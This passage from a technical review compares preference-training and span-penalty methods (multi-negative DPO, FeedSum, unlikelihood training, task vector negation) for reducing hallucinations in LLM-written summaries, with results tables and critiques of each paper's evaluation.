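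A stricter measure would have left more room for improvement in *TrueBrief* too. Like AlignScore, the faithfulness score is an average, so it can hide a false statement. After training, 76 of 100 test summaries from the 0.5-billion-parameter model scored below 0.9, compared with 52 from the 1.5-billion model and 31 from the 3-billion model. So nearly a third of the 3-billion model's summaries apparently still contained an error, although its average was 0.93. Comparing the share of summaries below 0.9 after SFT and after DPO would better test whether DPO helps larger models, but the paper gives this share only for the models trained with its own method.

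A model can also raise its faithfulness score by writing less, which is why the paper reports the balanced score. The smallest model doesn't seem to have done this, since GPT-4o rated its completeness 2.66 out of 5 after DPO and 2.54 after SFT. The 3-billion-parameter model scored lower after DPO than after SFT on both completeness (3.43 against 3.52) and relevance (4.09 against 4.22). These differences are within one standard deviation, but they give no reason to prefer DPO at that size.

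Using a larger model helped more than either kind of training. Before this training, the 1.5-billion-parameter model scored 0.81, higher than the 0.5-billion model after DPO, and the 3-billion model beat the trained 1.5-billion one. Preference training is therefore most useful to a developer who can't run a larger model.

### Three rejected summaries instead of one

Lakara and colleagues also tested whether a model learns more from several rejected summaries of the same source. They made three for each good summary, with one sentence, half the sentences or all of them paraphrased, and used them in three ways:

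- **Sep-DPO** makes three ordinary preference pairs, each with the same chosen summary.
- **Add-DPO** compares the chosen summary with the average of the three rejected ones.
- **PL-DPO** treats the four summaries as competitors and trains the model to rank the chosen one first, with no preference among the others. The name refers to the Plackett–Luce model, which extends Bradley–Terry from two options to several.

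| Training | 0.5 billion | 1.5 billion | 3 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO, one rejected summary | 0.77 | 0.86 | 0.93 |
| Sep-DPO | 0.74 | – | – |
| Add-DPO | 0.74 | 0.84 | 0.93 |
| PL-DPO | 0.73 | 0.85 | 0.92 |

TrueBrief concludes that "less is more" because extra rejected summaries add noise and obscure the difference between faithful and hallucinated text. It claims that DPO always did better than the alternatives, but Add-DPO equalled it on the 3-billion-parameter model. The gaps between methods are widest for the smallest model, where the standard deviations are 0.04 or 0.05.

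The comparison also changes both the number of rejected summaries and how heavily they were edited. DPO's 0.77 matches the result for light additions, so its single rejected summary was apparently lightly edited. The other methods added two summaries with heavier edits, which had already lowered the score in the test of error mixtures. Using three different lightly edited summaries would have been a fairer test of whether the number matters.

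#### An error in the additive loss

With $\rho(y)$ again standing for a summary's log-ratio, the printed Add-DPO loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{Add}} = -\mathbb{E}\Big[\log \sigma\Big(\beta\,\rho(y_w) - \frac{\beta}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k-1} \rho(y_{l_i})\Big)\Big].$$

Lakara and colleagues describe the second term as an average and set $k = 4$, which counts the chosen summary and the three rejected ones. The formula therefore adds three log-ratios and divides by four, so the rejected summaries get three quarters of their proper weight. Dividing by $k-1$ would correct this.

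The mistake may be only a misprint, but if it is also in the code, Add-DPO's results don't show how well averaging works. Suppose training raises the log-ratios of all four summaries by 4, which makes the model no better at telling them apart. With $\beta = 0.5$, the correct margin is $0.5 \times 4 - 0.5 \times 4 = 0$. The printed formula gives $0.5 \times 4 - 0.125 \times 12 = 0.5$, and the loss falls from 0.693 to 0.474. With that formula, training could reduce the loss by making faithful and hallucinated summaries more probable together.

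#### Averaging and easy examples

Even correct averaging can almost stop training before the model has learned from every rejected summary. For example, if the chosen summary and the lightly edited one still have log-ratios of 0 while the other two rejected summaries have fallen to $-6$ and $-15$, the three rejected summaries average $-7$. With $\beta = 0.5$, the margin is then 3.5 and the gradient weight is only 0.03, although the model has learned nothing about the lightly edited summary. PL-DPO avoids this by giving each rejected summary its own weight, which would be about 0.49 for the lightly edited one.

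Research on recommendation systems, which predict the item a user will want next, has found this difference in practice. *DynamicPO* (2026) reports that the score of one averaging method rose from 0.6218 with one rejected item to 0.6332 with three, then fell to 0.5847 with 15. The paper attributes the fall to easy examples outweighing the few difficult ones. With a loss of the same kind as PL-DPO, from *On Softmax Direct Preference Optimization for Recommendation* (2024), scores kept improving, from 0.6389 with one rejected item to 0.6754 with 19.

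For models that work with images and text, *Importance Sampling for Multi-Negative Multimodal Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) found that three carefully chosen rejected images worked better than one or two, and that more than three brought no further benefit. "Less is more" is therefore not a general rule. In these studies the rejected examples were different items or images, while *TrueBrief*'s three summaries are edits of the same text and may share the same false names, so the second and third may have added little useful training signal.

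### Correcting errors instead of inserting them

RAG-HAT, which Song and colleagues published in 2024, makes pairs by correcting errors instead of inserting them. A trained detector finds and describes the hallucinations in an existing text, and the system uses these descriptions to write a corrected version, which becomes the chosen text. Lakara and colleagues consider RAG-HAT the closest earlier work to their own.

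Correcting errors, as RAG-HAT does, has an advantage over inserting them when the original summaries are unreliable. If a good summary in *TrueBrief* contains an unsupported detail that the editing doesn't change, the detail appears in both versions, and DPO does little to discourage it. RAG-HAT could remove that detail. It also corrects errors that occurred naturally, so the developer doesn't have to guess which kinds a model will make.

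RAG-HAT has the disadvantage of depending on its detector. On RAGTruth summaries, the detector missed 41% of those that contained a hallucination, and 23% of those it flagged contained none. "Correcting" a sound summary may add an error to the text that the model is supposed to prefer. *TrueBrief* avoids this problem because its developers know which names they changed.

*TrueBrief* includes its own detector, a simple classifier that uses a small model's internal signals. Its best F1 score, which combines those two percentages, was 0.45, against 0.67 for RAG-HAT. The paper compares the two systems only as detectors, so it doesn't show whether inserting errors or correcting them trains the more faithful summariser.

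## FeedSum: ranking summaries by feedback from a language model

Some of the methods described so far made summaries more faithful but also less specific. In *Learning to Summarize from LLM-generated Feedback*, Song, Yun and colleagues (2025) had a language model score summaries for completeness and conciseness as well as faithfulness, and used the scores to choose preference pairs for DPO. They presented the method and its dataset, FeedSum, at the NAACL conference.

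### From thirteen summaries to a preference pair

Song and colleagues took 2,000 documents from each of seven datasets, which cover news, how-to guides, government reports, medical papers, everyday dialogue, interviews and meetings. Thirteen models summarised each document, producing 182,000 summaries. Three were older summarisers, including BART and PEGASUS, and ten were large language models, up to GPT-4 Turbo. About 125,000 summaries remained after the researchers removed unusable feedback and documents too long for the scoring model.

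The most detailed feedback uses a scoring method called FineSurE. A language model first splits the document's reference summary into key facts, each a short statement of one fact. Llama3-70B then checks each summary sentence against the document and each key fact against the summary. This gives three percentages:

- **Faithfulness** is the share of summary sentences without a factual error.
- **Completeness** is the share of key facts that the summary contains.
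- **Conciseness** is the share of summary sentences that contain at least one key fact.

Omissions count only against completeness. *Towards Multi-dimensional Evaluation of LLM Summarization across Domains and Languages* (2025) likewise instructs annotators not to mark a sentence inconsistent with the source just because it leaves out details. The yes-or-no consistency labels that Feng and colleagues got from ChatGPT and GPT-4 do not measure omissions.

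The composite score is the average of the three scores. A summary can be the chosen one if its composite score is at least 80%, and the rejected one must score at least 20 points lower. The ferry article has four key facts: the Aurora left Bergen, it left on Monday, it carried 210 passengers, and engineers had repaired its engine. Here are four invented summaries of the article.

| Summary | Faithfulness | Completeness | Conciseness | Composite |
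|---|---|---|---|---|
| A. The Aurora left Bergen on Monday with 210 passengers. Engineers had repaired its engine. | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| B. The Aurora left Bergen on Monday with 210 passengers. Engineers had repaired its ageing engine. | 50% | 100% | 100% | 83% |
| C. Engineers had repaired the Aurora's engine. | 100% | 25% | 100% | 75% |
| D. Engineers had repaired the Aurora's engine. They worked over the weekend. | 100% | 25% | 50% | 58% |

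C is faithful but too incomplete to be chosen, and it would be rejected in a pair with A. D is also faithful, but it ranks below B, which has an unsupported detail ("ageing"), so DPO would train the model to prefer the less faithful summary. A summary with perfect completeness and conciseness needs a faithfulness of only 40% to be chosen.

Completeness can also conflict with faithfulness, because the reference may contain things the source doesn't. In the paper's example, the source is a radio transcript about the Pakistani president's visit to Washington. One of the five key facts from the reference is that officials describe the visit as private, which isn't in the transcript, so no faithful summary could score 100% for completeness. The pair still looks sound. The chosen summary scored 100%, 60% and 100%, while the rejected one scored 25%, 60% and 50% and included a made-up attack on the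 US embassy in Islamabad.

### Four kinds of feedback

Song and colleagues scored the 125,000 document-summary pairs in four ways, then made 92,000 preference pairs from each set of scores. When the scores ran from 1 to 5, the chosen summary had to score at least 4 and the rejected one at least a point lower than the chosen one.

| Configuration | Scoring model | Feedback | Correlation with human scores | Rejected summaries from older models |
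|---|---|---|---|---|
| C1 | Llama3-8B | One overall score, 1 to 5 | 0.36 | 60.7% |
| C2 | Llama3-70B | One overall score, 1 to 5 | 0.47 | 74.4% |
| C3 | Llama3-70B | Three scores, 1 to 5 | 0.59 | 81.2% |
| C4 | Llama3-70B | Three percentages from checks on sentences and key facts | 0.65 | 30.9% |

The last column shows a weakness of the coarse scores. In C1 to C3, most pairs contrast a large language model's summary with an older summariser's, so a model trained on them can learn to avoid BART's style without learning much about faithfulness. LESSON had a similar problem. In C4, the older models wrote 19.3% of the chosen summaries, compared with 5% to 11% in the others.

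### Faithfulness under each configuration

The next table shows only the faithfulness scores for Llama3-8B after DPO with each kind of feedback. Llama3-70B and GPT-4o each scored the summaries with FineSurE, and human annotators checked a smaller sample.

| Model | Llama3-70B as judge | GPT-4o as judge | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3-8B, untrained | 0.864 | 0.864 | 0.902 |
| DPO with C1 | 0.836 | 0.843 | 0.868 |
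| DPO with C2 | 0.878 | 0.880 | 0.947 |
| DPO with C3 | 0.889 | 0.881 | 0.925 |
| DPO with C4 | 0.931 | 0.901 | 0.980 |
| Llama3-70B, untrained | 0.931 | 0.925 | 0.953 |

C4 did best under all three, and C1 made the model less faithful than before. Scoring three qualities instead of one made no clear difference when the scores were coarse, since people rated C2 above C3.

C4 leads under the first judge partly because the same model scored the training summaries by the same method, so C4 was trained directly for this measure. With GPT-4o as the judge, the gain in faithfulness falls from 0.067 to 0.037. Only C4 uses key facts from human-written references, so it differs from C3 in more than how fine-grained its feedback is.

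The other two qualities improved as well:

| Model | Completeness, Llama3-70B | Completeness, people | Conciseness, Llama3-70B | Conciseness, people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3-8B, untrained | 0.583 | 0.636 | 0.450 | 0.784 |
| DPO with C1 | 0.594 | 0.669 | 0.453 | 0.826 |
| DPO with C2 | 0.595 | 0.675 | 0.514 | 0.840 |
| DPO with C3 | 0.581 | 0.664 | 0.516 | 0.869 |
| DPO with C4 | 0.614 | 0.697 | 0.659 | 0.959 |
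| Llama3-70B, untrained | 0.596 | 0.659 | 0.487 | 0.792 |

Conciseness accounts for about two thirds of C4's gain in the composite under the Llama3-70B judge. It's also the easiest of the three to raise artificially, because it counts sentences rather than words. A one-sentence summary scores 100% if it contains any key fact. In the paper's sample dialogue about a Thanksgiving dinner, the untrained model wrote six sentences and the C4 model wrote one of 46 words. That's one selected example, but sentence length would be worth checking across the whole test set.

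Faithfulness needed less data than conciseness did. Increasing the number of preference pairs from 23,000 to the full 92,000 raised conciseness from 0.611 to 0.659, while faithfulness went from 0.937 to 0.931.

Song and colleagues also tried DPO with other researchers' datasets. Training on 5,000 FeedSum pairs gave a faithfulness of 0.913, compared with 0.874 for 1,000 pairs based on human feedback. About 5,000 pairs with synthetic errors, from SYNFAC-EDIT, lowered faithfulness to 0.789. These pairs come only from clinical notes, so the result suggests that they may not transfer to other kinds of document, but it isn't a fair test of inserted errors in general.

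### Comparison with larger models

The trained 8-billion-parameter model had a higher composite score than much larger models. It scored 0.735, compared with 0.671 for the untrained Llama3-70B and 0.678 for GPT-4o, according to the model card from DISLab, the name under which the researchers released their models. GPT-4o was more faithful (0.940 against 0.931) and more complete (0.657 against 0.614), so the small model's higher average than GPT-4o came entirely from conciseness, where it scored 0.659 and GPT-4o scored 0.437.

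The comparison with Llama3-70B depends on the judge. The two models tied on faithfulness when Llama3-70B was the judge, the larger one scored higher with GPT-4o, and the smaller one scored higher with human annotators. The human evaluation covered 70 summaries per model, with three annotators on each task. If those summaries contained about 200 sentences, the smaller model's lead of 0.027 over Llama3-70B is only about 1.5 standard errors. Its gain of 0.078 over its untrained version is more than three standard errors, so that improvement is probably real.

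Song and colleagues give results for other model sizes, as does DISLab's *SummLlama3.2-3B* model card. These results, which all come from the automatic evaluation, are relevant to *TrueBrief*'s claim that preference training helps small models most.

| Model | Faithfulness before | After DPO with FeedSum | Share of the gap to 1 closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, 2 billion | 0.558 | 0.613 | 12% |
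| Llama3.2, 3 billion | 0.814 | 0.867 | 28% |
| Llama3, 8 billion | 0.864 | 0.931 | 49% |
| Llama3, 70 billion | 0.931 | 0.950 | 28% |

The smallest model, Gemma, closed the smallest share of the gap. It may be a special case, since it sometimes produced garbled text for long documents, but there is no sign here that the benefit shrinks steadily as models grow.

### Does training for faithfulness alone cost anything?

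For the second comparison, Song and colleagues picked the pairs using one C4 score at a time. They don't give averages for these three models, but these can be calculated from the other figures.

| Quality used to pick the pairs | Faithfulness | Completeness | Conciseness | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained) | 0.864 | 0.583 | 0.450 | 0.632 |
| Faithfulness | 0.942 | 0.577 | 0.686 | 0.735 |
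| Completeness | 0.846 | 0.640 | 0.438 | 0.641 |
| Conciseness | 0.877 | 0.493 | 0.892 | 0.754 |
| All three (C4) | 0.931 | 0.614 | 0.659 | 0.735 |

Training for faithfulness alone lowered completeness by only 0.006 and raised conciseness by 0.236, perhaps because a sentence that the document doesn't support seldom contains a key fact. Faithfulness was 0.011 higher and completeness 0.037 lower than with training on all three qualities.

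The small loss of completeness is reassuring, because it could easily have been larger. Yun, Oh and colleagues (2025) point out in *ReFeed* that a model can fix a minor error by replacing the wrong phrase or by deleting the whole sentence, and that deletion loses key information. In FeedSum, training for other qualities produced clearer conflicts. Training for conciseness lowered completeness by 0.090, and training for completeness made the model slightly less faithful.

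The composite average is a poor target for anyone who cares mainly about faithfulness. Training for conciseness alone gave the highest average, although the model covered fewer than half of the key facts. KTO, a method that learns from unpaired summaries marked good or bad, had nearly the same average as DPO on the C4 feedback (0.730 against 0.735), but its faithfulness was only 0.809, well below that of the untrained model.

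Ye and colleagues, who made their labels from the votes of automatic metrics, argue that the right balance between factual consistency and style depends on how the summary will be used. A plain average fixes that balance in advance. One alternative is to set minimum scores, so that extra coverage can't make up for a false statement. To train a model that revises summaries, Yun and colleagues kept a revision only if it had no unfaithful sentence, scored at least 0.5 on completeness and conciseness, and improved on the original in all three respects.

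Another approach is to let the user choose the balance between completeness and conciseness. Liu, Ding and Henao (2026), in *Learning to Control Summaries with Score Ranking*, found that the C4-trained Llama3-8B wrote overly concise summaries even when the prompt asked for completeness. They used FeedSum's summaries to train models under three prompts, which asked for a complete, a concise or a balanced summary. In a test, five annotators judged the summary written under the more completeness-oriented prompt to be more complete 85% of the time. Liu and colleagues report that faithfulness stayed high.

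### SFT on the same feedback

For SFT, Song and colleagues used the C4 scores to select one target summary per document. Abstractiveness here is the average share of the summary's single words, three-word sequences and five-word sequences that don't occur in the document.

| Training | Faithfulness | Completeness | Conciseness | Abstractiveness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.864 | 0.583 | 0.450 | 0.696 |
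| SFT on human references | 0.774 | 0.496 | 0.666 | 0.516 |
| SFT on the summary with the best composite | 0.894 | 0.551 | 0.572 | 0.588 |
| SFT on the most faithful summary | 0.903 | 0.545 | 0.536 | 0.559 |
| SFT on the most complete summary | 0.871 | 0.597 | 0.511 | 0.594 |
| SFT on the most concise summary | 0.874 | 0.483 | 0.632 | 0.488 |
| DPO with C4 | 0.931 | 0.614 | 0.659 | 0.691 |

Training on human references made the model much less faithful, as one would expect given their unsupported details. Training on carefully selected summaries worked better, but not as well as DPO. With faithfulness as the only training goal, SFT reached 0.903 and DPO 0.942.

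SFT also made the summaries copy more, whereas with DPO they stayed about as abstractive as before. This is some of the best evidence so far that preference training can improve faithfulness without teaching a model to copy the source. Copying had been a possible explanation for the gains from repeated MPO training and from SCOPE.

The comparison doesn't show that the rejected summaries caused the difference, though. DPO used 92,000 pairs from at most 14,000 documents, so many documents had several chosen summaries, while SFT used only one per document. SFT also made about seven passes through its targets in 3,000 steps, which could encourage overfitting, while DPO made about two passes through its pairs in 6,000 steps. SFT on all of the chosen summaries would have been a better control.

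### Several judgments in one reward for dialogue

A model summarising a conversation can also attribute a promise or a refusal to the wrong speaker. In *Beyond Overlap Metrics*, Mei, Zuo and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3 on SAMSum's messenger conversations, first with SFT and then with GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning. In GRPO, the model writes several summaries of each dialogue and learns from how their rewards compare.

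Their basic reward measures similarity to the reference summary in wording, meaning and length. To this they added a score from a language-model judge, which weighs four things:

| Criterion | Weight |
|---|---|
| Coverage of key information | 40% |
| Correct inference of implied motives and attitudes | 30% |
| Faithfulness | 20% |
| Conciseness | 10% |

The judge gives one overall score from 1 to 5, so the percentage weights in its prompt are guidance rather than a formula for calculating the score. The prompt also ranks faithfulness above inference, which contradicts those weights.

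Adding the judge's score raised faithfulness from 0.666 to 0.796 when the model answered directly, and from 0.685 to 0.835 when it reasoned in writing first. Faithfulness is the share of a summary's claims that a hallucination detector, HHEM-2.1-Open, classifies as supported by the dialogue. ROUGE-L fell by about one point in both cases. The human-written references scored only 0.755, so either many of them contain unsupported claims or the detector scores summaries of dialogue too low.

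Faithfulness improved a great deal even though the judge's instructions gave it a weight of only 20%. The other criteria may have helped, since the one on inference also penalises fabrication. Mei and colleagues didn't train a model with a reward for faithfulness alone, so their results don't show whether that would have improved faithfulness more or less than the combined reward did.

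## Training on marked hallucinated spans without preference pairs

FeedSum's preference pairs show a model which of two summaries is better, but not which words make the other one worse. In *Enhancing Faithfulness in Abstractive Summarization via Span-Level Fine-Tuning*, Huang, Yan and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o mark the unfaithful words in individual summaries, then trained models to avoid those words. They did not rank summaries against each other.

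### A dataset of marked summaries

Four models with 1 to 8 billion parameters summarised sources from CNN/DM, SAMSum and XSum. For each summary, GPT-4o wrote out its reasoning and listed every span of text that was unfaithful to the source. Summaries with no marked spans counted as faithful. The training set has 111,897 summaries, of which 64,219 are faithful and 47,678 have at least one marked span.

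Small models made far more errors. GPT-4o found unfaithful spans in 83% of the SAMSum summaries by Llama3.2-1b, compared with 30% of those by Llama3.1-8b. In these summaries, the spans covered 42.6% of the smaller model's tokens and 22.9% of the larger one's, so a span is often longer than a wrong name or date.

The marked spans can also include words the source supports. In the labelling prompt's worked example about a plane crash, the summary gives 76 deaths instead of 67, and the sample answer marks only "76". But it also marks all of "the jet made an evasive maneuver", although only the manoeuvre is unsupported.

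As in LESSON, stronger models wrote most of the good examples. The two larger models wrote 69% of the faithful summaries, and the two smaller models wrote 68% of the faulty summaries.

### Three ways to use the marks

A number $\epsilon$ between 0 and 1 sets the weight of the unfaithful examples. The first two techniques both train the model on faithful summaries with the ordinary SFT loss, multiplied by $1-\epsilon$. They differ in the loss for the set $H$ of marked tokens. The model's probability for token $w$ is written $p(w)$.

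**Gradient ascent** reverses the sign of the SFT loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{GA}} = \epsilon \sum_{w \in H} \log p(w)$$

**Unlikelihood training**, the older penalty that CPO also uses, raises the probability of everything except the marked token:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{UL}} = -\epsilon \sum_{w \in H} \log\big(1 - p(w)\big)$$

**Task vector negation** works on the model's weights instead. Huang and colleagues fine-tune one copy of the model on faithful summaries and another on unfaithful ones. Subtracting the original weights $\theta_{\text{pre}}$ from each copy gives two "task vectors", $\tau_{\text{pos}}$ and $\tau_{\text{neg}}$, which record what the training changed. The final model is

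$$\theta = \theta_{\text{pre}} + (1-\epsilon)\,\tau_{\text{pos}} - \epsilon\,\tau_{\text{neg}}.$$

The paper doesn't specify whether the second copy trains on whole unfaithful summaries or only on their marked spans. If it trains on whole summaries, this technique uses the marks only to sort summaries into two groups.

### One sentence under each technique

Suppose GPT-4o has marked "in thick fog" in the summary "The Aurora left Bergen in thick fog after engine repairs", because the ferry article doesn't mention the weather. The table shows how strongly each loss pushes down the model's raw score for five of the ten words. The probabilities are invented, but the values of $\epsilon$ come from the main experiment. For DPO, $\beta$ is 0.1, training has just begun, and the chosen summary has quite different wording.

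| Word | Probability | Gradient ascent, $\epsilon = 0.01$ | Unlikelihood, $\epsilon = 0.5$ | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| left | 0.40 | 0 | 0 | 0.030 |
| **in** | 0.10 | 0.009 | 0.05 | 0.045 |
| **thick** | 0.20 | 0.008 | 0.10 | 0.040 |
| **fog** | 0.90 | 0.001 | 0.45 | 0.005 |
| after | 0.30 | 0 | 0 | 0.035 |

The columns have different scales, so values can only be compared within a column. Gradient ascent and unlikelihood training leave the true words alone, while DPO pushes down "after" almost as strongly as "in".

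Within the false phrase, unlikelihood training pushes hardest on "fog", which is nearly certain once the model has written "in thick". That may only change the phrase to "in thick cloud". Gradient ascent pushes hardest on "in", where the sentence first goes wrong and a correction is more useful. But it keeps pushing hard even after a marked word has become improbable. When the word's probability has fallen to 0.001, gradient ascent pushes with a strength close to its maximum of 0.01, while unlikelihood training pushes with a strength of only 0.0005. The gradient ascent loss also has no lower limit, so training can keep reducing it by making marked words ever less probable.

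DPO can be almost as precise if the pair is well matched. Suppose the chosen summary is "The Aurora left Bergen on Monday after engine repairs" and the rejected one has "in thick fog" in place of "on Monday". The effects on the first four words cancel, so the contrast starts at the fifth. DPO then makes the last three words more probable after "on Monday" and less probable after "in thick fog". *GAW-PO* (2026) instead proposes giving each rejected token its own weight between 0 and 1 in the DPO loss. With a weight of 1 for "in thick fog" and 0 elsewhere, DPO would penalise only the marked span.

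Task vector negation has no column because it changes the whole model and could affect any word. Both task vectors probably share a component unrelated to faithfulness, such as how to write a summary. With $\epsilon = 0.3$, the final model keeps $0.7 - 0.3 = 0.4$ of that component, and with $\epsilon = 0.5$ it would keep none.

### Which technique worked best

The baseline is SFT on the faithful summaries alone. G-Eval prompts a language model, here GPT-4o, to score consistency from 1 to 5. The table lists G-Eval first and AlignScore second, averaged over the three datasets.

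| Model | SFT | Gradient ascent | Unlikelihood | Task vector negation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3.2-1b | 4.02 / 85.8 | 4.03 / 86.4 | 4.19 / 89.2 | 3.95 / 85.5 |
| SmolLM2-1.7b | 4.15 / 86.7 | 4.17 / 87.1 | 4.34 / 89.6 | 4.25 / 88.5 |
| OLMo2-7b | 4.52 / 89.6 | 4.55 / 90.3 | 4.68 / 91.9 | 4.66 / 91.8 |
| Llama3.1-8b | 4.63 / 90.2 | 4.67 / 90.9 | 4.75 / 91.7 | 4.74 / 92.9 |
| Mean | 4.33 / 88.1 | 4.36 / 88.7 | 4.49 / 90.6 | 4.40 / 89.7 |

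Unlikelihood training performed best overall, with average gains over SFT of 0.16 on G-Eval and 2.5 points on AlignScore. It beat SFT on both measures for every model and dataset, and had the best G-Eval score in 10 of the 12 model-dataset combinations. For Llama3.1-8b, task vector negation roughly matched unlikelihood training on G-Eval and beat it on AlignScore.

The CPO experiments had found the reverse, with unlikelihood training performing slightly worse than SFT. Huang and colleagues probably ran the better test of this technique, because they had about ten times as much training data as LESSON provides and gave the penalty as much weight as the SFT term.

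Gradient ascent improved scores so little that chance could explain many of its individual results. If G-Eval scores vary by about a point between summaries, the difference between two averages, each over 1,000 summaries, has a standard error of about 0.045. Most of the gains from gradient ascent are smaller than that, although G-Eval scores rose in 11 of 12 cases.

Task vector negation lowered Llama3.2-1b's G-Eval score on all three datasets, with a drop from 3.88 to 3.74 on XSum, where gradient ascent also lowered it slightly. The paper's statement that all three techniques improved every model is therefore wrong. Task vector negation may hurt a small model because the model has more to learn about summarising in general, and the negation subtracts part of that learning.

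Gradient ascent also damaged models so badly at higher values of $\epsilon$ that they could no longer write coherent text, which is consistent with its penalty having no limit. Unlikelihood training still improved on SFT at $\epsilon = 0.7$. Huang and colleagues compared these settings on the three datasets and do not describe a separate validation set, so the chosen values may be slightly overfitted to the test data.

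There are no separate scores for coherence, fluency or coverage, and no human evaluation, so gains that came from leaving out content would go unnoticed. *Towards Minimal Targeted Updates of Language Models with Targeted Negative Training* (2024), which trained a much smaller model on automatically flagged hallucinations in its own XSum summaries, also measured how similar the new summaries were to the old ones. This comparison takes little effort and can help find unintended changes.

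Huang and colleagues report a third faithfulness measure, BARTScore, but they discount it because it often conflicted with the other two. They suspect that lowering token probabilities in training also lowers BARTScore. That explanation doesn't fit unlikelihood training, which raised BARTScore in 9 of 12 cases. Task vector negation lowered BARTScore for both Llama models on every dataset, which is a further reason to prefer unlikelihood training.

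In one published example, from a SAMSum conversation, Pam has to shop, cook and clean for a birthday party and asks Robert to collect some balloons. He agrees and asks her to text him the shop's address. The SFT model wrote that Robert would provide the address. After gradient ascent or unlikelihood training, the model correctly wrote that he had requested it. After task vector negation, the model wrote that Pam had asked for help with the shopping, cooking and cleaning, a mistake not in the SFT summary.

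### How reliable are the marks?

Huang and colleagues didn't compare GPT-4o's marks with human ones, and they list this among the study's limitations. Tests of related models give reason for concern. *RAGTruth* (2024) reports a precision of only 18.4% for GPT-4-turbo on its human-marked texts, which means that most of what the model marked was not hallucinated. Dong, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *SOPO*, tested newer models on the RAGTruth summaries by comparing marked characters:

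| Model | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 43.4% | 34.4% | 38.4 |
| GPT-5 | 24.9% | 68.4% | 36.5 |
| o3 | 40.7% | 60.1% | 48.5 |

Precision is the share of the model's marked text that people also marked, and recall is the share of the human-marked text that the model found. GPT-4o isn't in the table, but it would have to be much better than all three for its marks to be accurate.

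Part of the disagreement comes from where people draw the boundaries. *Enoki* (2026) describes a news summary in which annotators had marked a whole sentence when only the word "Waze" was wrong. A model that marked just that word would be right but have low recall. Broad human marks can't explain low precision, though, because a narrow mark inside a broad one still counts as correct.

Training penalises words that the source supports if they are wrongly marked, and a missed error can leave an unfaithful summary among the good examples. GPT-4o both marked the spans and acted as the G-Eval judge, so it may have overlooked the same errors both times, as CPO's judges may have done. AlignScore doesn't depend on GPT-4o and also showed gains, which makes it less likely that the improvement comes only from this overlap.

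### Marked spans compared with whole-summary training

The study doesn't include DPO, so it can't show that ranking summaries is unnecessary. The data might have allowed a comparison with DPO, because four models summarised articles from the same datasets. If one model's summary of an article was faithful and another's was not, the two would form a preference pair.

There is also no run that penalises every token of an unfaithful summary, so the gains over SFT could come from using bad examples at all rather than from marking which words are wrong.

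No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have compared span penalties with DPO on summaries. The direct comparisons are older and use SALT, which needs two versions of a summary to find the words that differ. *Improving Summarization with Human Edits* (2023) trained GPT-2 on summaries that people had corrected. DPO did better than SFT on only the corrected versions, but models trained with SALT more often favoured the corrected summary over the original. The paper argues that DPO suits such edits poorly because it penalises the whole rejected summary, most of which matches the corrected one. Mishra and colleagues tested both methods on clinical notes and found that SALT had a small lead over DPO.

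In *TIAO*, Li, Bao and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning to train Qwen2.5-7B on CNN/DM. The reward was for the whole summary, but they applied it only to selected words. They hid half of the article at random, measured how much the probability of each summary word changed, and trained on the 40% of words whose probability changed most. Consistency rose from 0.820 before training to 0.946, compared with 0.903 when the reward applied to every word. The same automatic evaluator, UniEval, supplied both the reward and the test scores, so the lead may partly reflect better optimisation of UniEval. Selecting words this way also differs from marking errors, because it can miss unsupported details. If the model added "in thick fog" from habit rather than from the article, the probability of those words might hardly change when part of the article is hidden, and training would then skip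 them.

In *BALTO*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) mark errors, mainly in answers based on supplied documents. Hallucinated tokens averaged 2.77% of a response in their financial test data, so a penalty on the whole response falls mostly on sound text. They worry that penalising only the false tokens could teach a model to write less, so they also reward the supported tokens, making the total reward equal to the total penalty. In the ferry sentence, each of the three false words would get $-1$ and each of the six supported words ("Aurora left Bergen" and "after engine repairs") would get $+0.5$. Across six combinations of model and benchmark, this raised faithfulness by an average of 3.1 points over the best competing method.

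Developers can also use marked spans to make preference pairs. In *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans*, CH-Wang, Svegliato and colleagues (2025) asked people to mark what they disliked in document-based answers. Llama-3.1-8B rewrote one marked span at a time, then learned to prefer each version to the one before. In human ratings, the resulting model had an Elo score of 1634, against 1465 for a model trained on ordinary pairs of ranked answers, which on the usual Elo scale means winning about 73% of comparisons. The raters judged overall quality rather than faithfulness, and the 95% interval for the lead runs from 4 to 247 points.

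Pairing the original answer with the fully rewritten one scored 1612, so most of that gain didn't depend on treating each span separately. DPO was also unstable on pairs that differed by a single edit and sometimes degenerated badly, so CH-Wang and colleagues used a related loss designed for similar pairs.

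## When general preference training makes summaries less faithful

Developers also use preference training to make chat models generally helpful and harmless. This training rewards the responses that raters or judges preferred, and they can prefer a summary that isn't faithful to its source.

In *Learning to Summarize from Human Feedback* (2020), Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI had people compare tens of thousands of pairs of summaries, mostly of Reddit posts, and used reinforcement learning to train a model to write the kind that people preferred. Such ratings turned out to be a weak guide to accuracy. In *Human Feedback Is Not Gold Standard* (2024), Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo asked annotators to give overall scores and to mark specific kinds of error, and found that the overall scores gave too little weight to factual errors. Annotators also noticed fewer factual errors when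 the text sounded assertive. This may partly explain why GPT-J's AlignScore fell slightly after DPO on human preferences.

### Documents that a model disagrees with

Newer models rarely get a plain news story badly wrong, so the harm is easier to see on sources that contain false or offensive claims. Zahraei, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Unfaithfulness*, wrote 940 pairs of such documents. Both documents in a pair use the same template, averaging 264 words, which reports the conclusion of a large research study. In the confirming version, the conclusion is something that models accept, and in the opposing version it is something that they reject. The pairs fall into three sets:

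| Set | Pairs | Confirming claim | Opposing claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety (health and science misinformation, social bias) | 386 | Infants should sleep on their backs | Infants should sleep on their stomachs |
| Capability (plain facts and mathematics) | 248 | The Earth orbits the Sun | The Sun orbits the Earth |
| Subjective (politics, history, open scientific questions) | 306 | Immigration has little effect on native wages | Immigration lowers native wages |

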